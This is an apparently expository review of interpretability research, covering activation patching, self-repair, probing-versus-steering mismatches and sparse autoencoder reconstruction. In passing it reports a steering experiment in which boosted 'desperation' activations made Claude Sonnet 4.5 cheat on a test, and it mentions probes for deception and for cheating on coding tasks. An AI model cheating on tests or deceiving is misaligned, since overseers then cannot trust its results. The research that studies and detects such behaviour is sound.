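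To check that one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the earlier layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the factor. At a factor of 0, the next layer could write in the direction of the missing contribution. Above a factor of 2, the opposition started to weaken. They suggest that steering may have to exceed what the next layer can correct, but didn't test this directly.

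A *dose curve* shows how the model behaves with a direction set to many different strengths, and ideally marks the range of strengths found in unaltered runs. An effect that grows steadily within this range is evidence about how the model normally works. If the effect appears only at ten times the normal maximum, the direction can be used to control the model but may do nothing at ordinary strengths.

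**Dormant pathways.** The misleading patch in Makelov and colleagues' toy network worked by switching on a dormant coordinate, and they found the same pattern in GPT-2-small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little to this tracking.

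Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect, here making the model prefer the wrong name. They trained one direction inside the feed-forward block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The block has 3,072 internal numbers but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activation can't affect anything later. They could therefore remove the part of the block's direction that lies in those dimensions and patch along the rest. They also removed the part of the residual stream direction that three attention heads important for the task can't read.

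The table shows what share of the model's log-odds preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

All three patches work in the residual stream. In the block, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch doesn't depend on anything the block has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token position must pass through, and confirming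 results by other means.

The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. Changing a feed-forward block's weights can make GPT-2-XL, a larger version of the model, give a new answer to a factual question. Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect almost vanished. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the block stored the fact.

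Several developers of distributed alignment search reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the effects are facts about the geometry of representations, and that even a good explanation can fail the test. Their example is the toy network's third coordinate, which carries the signal. Since the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, the direction (0, 0, 1) also splits into a part that can't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction gives an output of 5, while patching along the remainder gives only 1.8.

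This result depends on scaling. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but the remainder is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5 again. But the rescaled remainder of the "illusory" direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions. This happens because the toy network has a single output, which depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and both remainders lie along that direction. In GPT-2-small the block has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

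Wu and colleagues also note that the trained direction in the block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find anything. The log-odds score can be high even when the answer doesn't change. For example, a drop in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 scores about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the log-odds is a lot for one component, since three such components together would reliably change the answer.

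Another objection is that in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Almost any model has some direction that turns one particular answer into another. The remedy is to test on new examples, as Makelov and colleagues did in the name task with new names and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got similar results: 4% of answers matched the intended change when they patched the block, and 70% when they patched the residual stream. The dispute is therefore mostly about which claim the patch supports. The patch shows that altering the block can shift the model's preference. It is poor evidence that the block carries name order in the unaltered run, because patching the whole block has almost no effect. The block could still carry this information if two parts of it held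 the information with opposite signs and cancelled out. Makelov and colleagues admit this possibility but think it unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights.

### When an intervention hides an effect

Suppose an output is the sign of a + b, and a and b both equal s. Removing either one leaves the sign unchanged, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters. Researchers can find this kind of redundancy by removing components together.

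Later layers can also change what they do in response to an edit. McGrath and colleagues studied this *self-repair* in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the score of the token that the model had originally ranked first. For most layers and prompts, this lowered the score by less than losing the layer's own contribution would have, even though later layers had also lost an input.

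When one attention layer was removed, two changes in later layers partly made up for the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward blocks that normally push the top token's score down pushed it down less when it was already lower. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

Clamping separates a layer's own contribution from the response to its removal:

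total effect = Y(layer replaced) − Y(unaltered)

direct effect = Y(layer replaced, everything else clamped) − Y(unaltered)

If a layer adds 10 points to a token's score and later layers make up 7 of those points when it is removed, removing the layer has a direct effect of −10 and a total effect of −3.

A small total effect can also mean that the model cancels the contribution in every run. In another toy model from McGrath and colleagues, y = x − x, a later component always erases x, so y is zero whether or not x is removed. Removing x changes y only if the later component is held fixed. To distinguish erasure from self-repair, one must check what the later component does in the unaltered run.

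Clamping can hide effects too. Early layers in the 7-billion-parameter model had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work through later layers. They would look unimportant if everything else were clamped. A clamped network may also be in a state that no input produces. For both reasons, it makes sense to report total and direct effects.

### Pearl's hierarchy

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state which kind of causal question a result answers. They use the hierarchy of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal inference, and apply it to refusals:

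- **Association:** Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? A probe can answer this.
- **Intervention:** Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Patching and steering can answer this for the prompts and edits tested, but not for new kinds of jailbreak.
- **Counterfactual:** On this particular prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, would a certain change have made it refuse? The answer applies to that one run.

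Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They judged each claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording rather than false results.

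Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, because it concerns what would have happened on a given input without the component. Counterfactuals about a specific edit are easy to check in a language model, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To answer "Would the model have refused if it had represented the request as harmful?", researchers must decide which edit corresponds to that change and what should stay fixed.

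Even at the right level, several explanations may fit the same evidence. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers strengthened activations linked to desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model began to cheat on a test. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, this shows that the edit can control cheating, but not that desperation is a separate variable in the model's computation, since the edited pattern could mix several concepts. The evidence would be stronger if the edit worked on new kinds of prompt, left unrelated behaviour unchanged and combined predictably with other edits.

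### Is a useful result enough?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the problems it wants to solve. It starts with simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing, and develops new ones only when those fail. On this view, a steering direction that improves performance on a well-chosen proxy task is useful even if no one knows which variable it changes.

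Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task matters only if it rules out explanations that would work there but fail on the real problem. Suppose a direction makes a model refuse harmful requests in a test set. It might strengthen the model's representation of harm, or it might just make the model likely to begin with an apology. If every refusal in the test began with an apology, the test couldn't distinguish between these explanations. A task where the model has to stop halfway through a series of actions, without writing anything to the user, could. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the pragmatic approach, raises the related concern that the more researchers optimize a proxy, the more likely it is to drift away from the goal.

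The pragmatic standard is reasonable when people use a tool under the conditions they tested it in. It gives less reason to trust the tool elsewhere, which is a serious limitation in safety work, where the dangerous cases may be rare or new. A causal account can help by identifying which conditions matter, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to check whether its assumptions hold in deployment.

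## Experiments in which decoding and control come apart

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing*, which removes the information that a probe finds in an activation and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality*, they found that a probe's performance on a property does not necessarily correlate with how important that property is for the task.

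Later experiments found properties that are easy to decode but have little effect on the output when edited, and activations that strongly affect the output even though probes decode little from them. Either mismatch could come from the method. An edit can fail because it is at the wrong layer, too weak or along a poorly chosen direction, or because the model still uses a second copy of the information. A probe can fail because it is linear and the encoding isn't, or because the activation carries information other than the label.

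### Easy to decode, with little effect on behaviour

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model received factual statements and an instruction to deceive, and replied "True" or "False". One direction in layer 20 separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers decomposed this direction with an SAE of 16,384 features, removed different sets of 16 features from the activation, and counted how many answers flipped.

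| Removed from the activation | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not given |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features that rank high on both lists below | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
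| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The probe's score is the sum of each feature's activity multiplied by its alignment with the probe direction. When the researchers chose features by this product instead of by alignment alone, nearly three times as many answers flipped.

Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect them. The mismatch is in the ranking of the features, and the size of the edit can't explain it. The best-aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation's length, while the features on both lists made up only 5.7% and flipped twice as many answers.

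Cancellation could explain part of it. The alignment ranking ignores sign, so it can mix features that push the answer towards "True" with features that push it towards "False". Removing both kinds at once may leave the answer unchanged. The researchers saw such cancellation among the features on both lists. Removing 96 of them flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%.

A probe's weights can also depend on arbitrary training choices. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on the same task with different penalties on large weights. All reached at least 98% training accuracy, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely. With the strongest penalty, only 7% of the features on either top-30 list appeared on both.

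The SAE may also be a weak point. Its reconstruction preserved only 26% of the score of a second probe, which detects cheating on coding tasks in Qwen3-8B. Removing SAE features barely changed that probe's predictions on the real activation, so a failure to change behaviour would have been little evidence about the probe.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a clearer failure of control. They studied the realization effect, in which people tend to take more risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. They took activations from layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B on 756 pairs of prompts and subtracted the average for open accounts from the average for settled ones. On new pairs, the settled prompt scored higher along the resulting direction 91.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the prompts asked for a bet or an investment choice.

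Walsh and Barkett then added the direction at the last token of 648 prompts that asked for a bet of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median bet didn't change at any strength from −50 to +150. The average rose by 7 to 15 francs at the positive strengths, and by 12 francs at −50, where it should have fallen. They conclude that the direction tracks the account's status but isn't connected to the model's decision.

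They also argue that the edit was not too weak, because reversing a weak edit should at least have reversed its effect. This doesn't follow, since an edit that is too weak may have no reliable effect in either direction. A better way to judge the edit's strength is to compare it with the natural difference between settled and open prompts, which averaged 417 along the direction on the training pairs. If this is in the same units as the steering strengths, the largest edit was only about a third of that difference.

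Walsh and Barkett may instead have measured the difference along the raw vector v, before scaling it to length 1. The average difference of 417 would then be v·v, the squared length of v, so v would have a length of √417, or about 20. Even an edit of 50 would be more than twice the natural difference, so the edit was strong enough under this reading but not under the other.

The best layer for decoding can also be a poor layer for control. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that take text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, emotion probes trained on audio or images and tested on text did best at the last of 28 layers. Adding a joy direction at that layer raised the joy in the model's output by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than a random direction did. Adding joy directions at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55.

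Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares editing four layers with editing one. Layer 18 alone gave 0.15, and the confidence interval just included zero. The pattern across models is more informative. Steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through each model, whereas the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100%. Walsh and Barkett's choice of layer 18 in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, was reasonable because it is about 53% of the way through, but they note that they didn't test other layers or token positions.

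Steering experiments may also fail because they use the wrong direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 when used for steering and caused refusals and repetition. Averaging probes for several different conflicts gave much better control. More generally, *Steering off Course* (2025) found that in several model families, steering methods brought no improvement or made results worse, even after considerable tuning. A failed attempt to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a property.

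A steering test also needs a behaviour that depends on the property. Walsh and Barkett found that bets were sensitive to gains and losses in data pooled from 25 models. But within Gemma's matched pairs, the difference along the direction hardly correlated with the difference in bets (r = 0.07). If Gemma bets about the same whether an account is open or settled, there is no effect on betting for the direction to mediate. The model might still use the account's status for something else, such as answering a question about it. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to label each scenario, adding a similar direction at +100 raised the share of "realized" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%, and reversing it lowered the share to 12.0%. Some prompts in this test repeated the instructions by mistake, so Walsh and Barkett treat it only as a diagnostic.

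### Strong effects, but hard to decode

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a 12-layer vision transformer that counted up to ten black squares and rectangles on a grid with perfect accuracy. The model cuts an image into patches and handles each patch as a token. It also has a CLS token, which gathers information from the patches and supplies the final prediction.

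In the main experiment, one image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A. Huang and Chang took the token for A from the two-object image and patched it into the one-object image. Doing this in the middle layers changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, even though A looks the same in both images. The reverse patch changed the count from 2 to 1. The token must therefore have picked up information about the rest of the image.

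They also trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens:

| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object token | weakly decodable, patching changes the count | over 90% decodable, patching has no effect |
| CLS token | over 90% decodable, patching has no effect | over 90% decodable, patching changes the count |

The pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

In the standard design, the classifier's only input is the CLS token, and nothing after the last attention block can carry information from an object token to the CLS token. Editing object tokens at the end of the network therefore cannot change the prediction, which explains the null result there. In slightly earlier layers, several object tokens may carry the count redundantly. Patching all of them together would show whether they do.

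Redundancy is a more serious concern for the CLS token in the middle layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing information from the object tokens into it. If so, a patched CLS token receives the old image's count again in later layers. The model may normally use the count that the patch replaced, even though replacing it isn't enough to change the answer.

The object tokens in the middle layers raise the opposite problem, because the patch and the probe test different things. The patch replaces all 768 numbers in the token, while the probe tests for only one label, the exact count from 1 to 10, using a linear readout and about 750 training images. The token could hold the count in a nonlinear form, or something else that affects the count, such as whether there are other objects.

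Tests with more objects suggest that the tokens carry only partial information about the count. Huang and Chang patched the token for a rectangle from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle. The prediction rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. With a four-object source, patching the rectangle and one square together raised the prediction to 3 in two layers, but no combination of the rectangle and two squares produced 4. So the tokens have causal content for the count but do not encode it exactly. A probe trained to detect whether the image contains another object might well succeed, even though the probe for the exact count did poorly.

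In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's average activation on images from its average on text to get a vision–language axis, then removed this axis while the model answered text-only questions. At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on questions about coloured objects fell from 82.2% to about 6%, while accuracy on a logic task about who is lying rose by 2 points. None of 100 random directions matched the effect.

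At the same layer, however, a probe restricted to this axis distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with only 54.0% accuracy, while probes restricted to random directions averaged 82.5%. The two tasks use very different words, so they are easy to tell apart along most directions.

The choice of label can explain this mismatch, but a weak intervention can't, because the intervention had a huge effect. The axis was built to separate text from images, and on text-only questions every activation may lie at roughly the same place along it. The axis would then resemble the constant c in the earlier toy model y = c·s, where the output depends on c even though c is the same for every prompt.

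Edits that strengthen the axis also fit this account. Zhang and colleagues increased the existing component at layer 8 by up to 50%, and separately added the axis at various strengths. No task's accuracy changed by more than 1.2 points. They suggest that the model already uses the component at or near capacity. Whatever the reason, adding the direction had little effect at the same layer where removing it severely damaged performance. If they had only tried steering, as Walsh and Barkett did, they would have concluded that the axis didn't matter.

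### Readable early, but when does it become steerable?

A model might also learn to represent a property before it learns to use it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such a delay in Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints saved during training. The study covered six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four kinds of task. It measured three things at each checkpoint:

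- **Internal readability:** how well a linear probe predicts the target from the residual stream.
- **Behavioural readability:** how well the model's own score for an answer predicts the target.
- **Steering effect:** how much adding the probe's direction changes the answer score, compared with random directions of the same length.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint in every model size. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC rose from 0.524, close to chance, to 0.909 at the final checkpoint. Steering had almost no effect, and in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, its effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. Of the other five results, four were significantly negative, all at early checkpoints, and one was significantly positive, in the largest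 model at step 8,000.

Xun calls this "lagged coupling", but a lag implies that the second event eventually happens, and no model showed a positive steering effect at the end of training. Even the one positive result could be noise, because about one result in 48 would exceed two standard deviations by chance. The data support the claim that a property was readable before the model's answers reflected it, but they don't show that it later became steerable. Xun also preregistered two hypotheses about how the onset of these abilities depends on model size and training time, and the results for both were indeterminate. A replication on another model family, OLMo-2, counted as weak under the criterion chosen beforehand.

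The probes' early success may come from differences in wording that even an untrained network would preserve. Xun's checkpoints can't rule this out because they begin at step 1,000, even though that is less than 1% of the way through training. Using more early checkpoints is feasible. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which also follows Pythia models through training, used 20 before step 10,000, compared with Xun's four.

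Steering may have had no effect at the early checkpoints because the model couldn't yet do the task, and so had no later computation for the edit to influence. This explanation is less plausible for the late checkpoints. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's own answers eventually reached an AUROC of 0.968, so it had learned to use the relevant information, but adding the probe's direction still had no positive effect.

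One possible reason is the size of the edit. Xun's main measure adds a vector of length 1, but the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction grew by a factor of up to 57 with training and scale. The same edit was therefore a much smaller relative change in the later and larger models. This also complicates Xun's finding that the steering effect never exceeded 0.11% of the component's size, because that percentage falls as the component grows, even if the effect on the answer stays constant.

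Xun reports that stronger edits on a preset grid also had no effect, which counts against the explanation that the edits were too small, if the grid reached the component's normal range. Matching the random directions for length doesn't rule out that explanation, because both edits could be too small. An edit of the right size may also have no effect because it follows the wrong direction.

### Where the two partly coincide

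Models both represent the output language and use that representation. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) collected activations on parallel sentences in two languages, found the main directions along which the activations varied, and kept the one that best separated the languages. Adding this direction changed the output language in seven models from four families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

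The controls show that the edits did more than disrupt the model. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the direction to English prompts produced output in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. On Chinese prompts, random edits also pushed some of the larger Qwen models towards English, so part of the Chinese-to-English effect may be a tendency to fall back on English.

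In Qwen 3.5-2B, the effect of steering from English to Chinese still varied by layer, peaking in layers 17–23 and dipping around layer 12. Srivastav compared steering strength across layers but did not compare probe accuracy. The study therefore shows that one direction can be used for both decoding and steering, but not that both work best at the same layer.

Adding the language direction at layer 18, at twice the average gap between the languages, steered Chinese prompts towards English and cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.3%. But removing the language component in the early and middle layers left the share close to 89%. Removal had a large effect only at the last layer, where it cut the share to 17.6%.

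Removal may have failed in the middle layers because the edit was too small or because later layers restored the language information, so the result doesn't establish control without necessity. Srivastav's removal sets the component to its average over both languages, which is halfway between them, so it moves a typical Chinese activation by half the gap. The successful steering moved it by twice the gap. The prompt's other tokens are also still in Chinese, and later layers can bring the language information back from them.

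The choice of direction also mattered. Srivastav compared the language axis with a direction derived by another standard method, which contrasts pairs of activations. With edits of matched size, the language axis switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and the other direction in 11.2%. Because two directions built to capture the same contrast can differ twofold in how well they steer, a null result from one is hard to interpret.

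In the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' study of vision-language models, probe and intervention results seem to agree at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B. A probe restricted to the vision–language axis at that layer distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with 100% accuracy. Removing the axis there cut accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6 points.

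The agreement between the decoding and causal results is weaker than it looks, because in the first seven layers the axis beat random directions in decoding accuracy by at most about one standard deviation. Its average accuracy in layers 7–15 was 98.2%, so high accuracy wasn't specific to layer 5 either. A probe that used the whole activation was perfect at every layer, presumably because the two tasks use different words. The causal result is much more specific. Removing the axis from layers 0–7 harmed navigation by 15.2 points more than logic, while removing the same amount of the activation along random directions gave an average difference of −1.9 points.

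BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for interpreting and generating images, gave the opposite result. At layer 27, a probe along the interpreting pathway's axis identified the task with 72.9% accuracy, 2.65 standard deviations above random directions. But halving the component along this axis did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Halving the component along the generating pathway's axis harmed spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than logic tasks, so the intervention was strong enough to have an effect in that pathway.

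Zhang and colleagues then removed 16 dimensions from the interpreting pathway instead of weakening one. Accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on the controls, so these dimensions affect the output, but not spatial reasoning specifically. The two pathways may still be redundant, because amplifying the 16 dimensions after weakening the generating pathway's axis restored 6.9 points on spatial tasks and 5.1 on controls. The BAGEL results are therefore an example of a readable property that researchers couldn't isolate, rather than one that the model doesn't use.

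### Which mismatches survive

The object token at the end of the counting model is the best example of decodable information without influence. The model has no route from that token to its answer, so a stronger edit or a different direction could not change the result. The truth probe supports a narrower claim, that the features with the largest probe weights need not have the largest effects. This holds for equal numbers of features and despite the larger edit, but the evidence comes from one model and one layer.

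Qwen3-VL-8B's axis and the counting model's middle-layer tokens show the opposite mismatch, in which intervening has an effect but decoding is weak. A failed edit can't explain these cases. The evidence for weak decoding is less secure than the evidence for the effects, because the researchers tried only certain labels and linear probes. In the counting model, a nonlinear probe or a better label could close the gap between decoding and control. Even that might not help with the Qwen axis if the component is constant across text prompts.

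The results on risk-taking and on Pythia's training don't establish that the models make no use of the information the probes decoded. In both cases, a larger edit, or one at another layer or along another direction, might change the behaviour. A stronger test would start with pairs of prompts on which the model behaves differently because of the property. It would then take the activation's value along the tested direction in one prompt and patch it into the other, at several layers and at all token positions. If the behaviour still didn't change, patching the whole activation would show whether the problem was the direction or the location of the patch.

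## Reconstructive content: how much of an activation is recovered

Reconstruction starts with the whole activation, whereas probing and patching start with a property chosen in advance. Researchers compress the activation into a code, rebuild a vector from the code, and compare that vector with the original. The *reconstructive content* of the code is the part of the activation that the rebuilt vector recovers. The code is usually a short list of numbers, but it can also be a paragraph of text.

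Let x be the activation, x̂ the rebuilt vector and x̄ the mean activation. Then

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of a vector's squared entries. A code that does worse than always guessing the mean scores below 0.

### Variance and function

Squared errors along perpendicular directions add up. If direction i holds a share qᵢ of the variance, and the code recovers a fraction fᵢ of the variance along it, then

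FVE = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + …

So each direction counts in proportion to how much it varies. Later layers weight the same errors differently. If the rebuilt vector is off by a small amount eᵢ along direction i, the model's score for an answer changes by about

g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …

where gᵢ is the sensitivity of that score to direction i. The variance doesn't appear in this formula. The sensitivities depend on what later layers do with each direction, and they differ from one answer to another.

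Suppose an activation has 20 coordinates, each set to +1 or −1 by a separate fair coin toss, and the model answers "yes" when the last one is positive. A code that keeps the first 19 coordinates and replaces the last with its mean, 0, has an average squared error of 1 against a total variance of 20, so its FVE is 0.95. But the rebuilt vector contains no information about the answer. A code that keeps only the last coordinate preserves all the information about the answer, yet its FVE is 0.05.

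In real models, losing an important direction can lower the score even less. A reconstruction that omitted only the truth direction described earlier would score 0.925 on average over the nine tasks, and 0.995 on the task where that direction accounted for the smallest share of the variance.

### The SAE objective

A sparse autoencoder processes an activation in three steps:

1. **Encode.** It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset, which gives one number per feature.
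2. **Select.** It sets most of these numbers to zero. Some designs zero everything below a threshold, while others keep only the k largest.
3. **Decode.** It multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction and adds up the results, plus a second offset, to get x̂.

Training adjusts the matrix, the directions and the offsets to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a measure of how many features are active, or how strongly)

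Designs that keep exactly k features don't need the second term, but some limit on feature activity is essential because the dictionary is much larger than the activation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 46,080 features for the 768 numbers in a GPT-2-small activation. Without a limit, a dictionary that large could copy every activation perfectly without finding any structure in it.

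The objective determines which features are worth learning. If a feature adds a vector of length a to a share p of all activations, at right angles to everything else, and the objective adds a penalty of λ for each active feature, then learning this feature lowers the loss by p(a² − λ). A feature of length 2 that occurs on half of all tokens can lower the loss by up to 2. A feature of length 10 that occurs on one token in 10,000 can lower it by at most 0.01, even if that feature determines whether the model refuses a request.

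### Putting the rebuilt activation back

A second, more direct test of function is to run the model with x̂ in place of x and see how its predictions change. One measure is the increase in cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token). Another is the KL divergence, which compares the new distribution over all next tokens with the original and is zero when the two are identical.

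GPT-2-small had a loss of 3.139 on Braun and colleagues' test text. Replacing its layer 6 activations with reconstructions from a standard SAE, which used about 69 features per token, added 0.145 to the loss. The geometric mean probability of the correct token therefore fell to about 87% of its previous value. The increase in loss can be large in bigger models too. EleutherAI, a research group, cites an SAE with 16 million features that raised GPT-4's loss by as much as training the model with 90% less compute would have.

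Size and function are related, however. When EleutherAI rebuilt activations in Gemma 2 9B from only some of the active features, keeping the strongest ones restored the model's predictions with far fewer features than keeping a random selection. Keeping the strongest 20% gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as keeping all of them.

The loss is an average over ordinary text, so it can hide damage to a rare behaviour. The truth-probe experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* illustrates how a reconstruction could miss enough of an activation to cause such damage. The SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations, so the missing part was at least 46% as long as the activation (√(1 − 0.89²) = 0.46). Removing features only 5.7% as long as the activation flipped about one in eight answers. The researchers subtracted these features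 from the original activation rather than from the reconstruction, so their edits left the missing part in place.

### What SAEs miss

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the SAE residual x − x̂ in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the residual on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. The residual's squared length was easier to predict linearly, with 70–95% of its variance explained for most SAEs.

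A linear map can predict the residual when the SAE consistently misses the same parts of activation space, but no map could if the residual were random noise. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain the result. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if that were the only error, the predicted residual would point in the same direction as the activation. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

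By contrast, the part of the residual that the map could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers as SAEs grew wider with the number of active features fixed. Engels and colleagues suggest that this part contains few features that a larger SAE would learn. When they trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, 59% of the variance remained unexplained for the unpredictable part and 54% for the predictable one, a modest difference. The claim that the unpredictable part would stay the same size in even larger SAEs is an extrapolation. Restoring either part to the reconstruction recovered lost model performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

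### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues, also in 2024, froze the language model, inserted the SAE, and trained it to minimize the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE inserted, instead of the squared error. With the same number of active features, these *end-to-end* SAEs raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did. They needed about 28 active features per token to reach a similar loss, compared with 69 for standard SAEs. Training took two to three and a half times as long.

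In GPT-2-small, a standard SAE uses capacity to reconstruct a direction that has little effect on the model's output after the first token. Before layer 10, the direction with the most variance mainly marks the first token of a text. Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along this direction, at every later token, with a value from another text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, the smallest among the 30 directions with the most variance. The standard SAE still reconstructed the component faithfully. In one region of their feature map, where all the features pointed partly away from this direction, they counted 593 features from the standard SAE and 2 from an SAE trained mainly on outputs.

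Matching the output also has a weakness, because a model can reach the same prediction through different intermediate activations. Inserting the purely end-to-end SAE changed activations in later layers much more than inserting a standard SAE did, and training it with another random seed produced quite different features. Braun and colleagues therefore added a penalty for squared error in all later layers. This version needed about 37 features per token, found similar features with different seeds, and kept later activations close to the originals.

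### A good score with the wrong features

These 2024 results left open whether a high FVE means that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested this on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Many different dictionaries can rebuild the same vectors fairly well, so a high FVE doesn't identify the one that generated them.

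Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which either the feature directions or the patterns of activity were random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability (compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs), 0.69 for probing with a few features (compared with 0.72), and 0.73 for causal editing (compared with 0.72). This is stronger evidence against the tests than against the SAEs, because trained features may still be better in ways that these tests don't detect.

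### Rebuilding, detecting and steering

A feature that helps reconstruct activations may be poor at detecting the concept in its label or at steering a model to produce it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses at four layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from existing labels for SAE features. For detection, each method had to pick out texts containing the concept. For steering, a language model gave the output three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

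| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using labelled texts to choose the SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the SAEs' poor detection therefore came from bad labels rather than from the dictionary, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labelling favours shallow, word-level concepts. But the features chosen this way were no better at steering. The mismatch was more extreme for the linear probe, which was excellent at detection but worse than the SAE features at steering.

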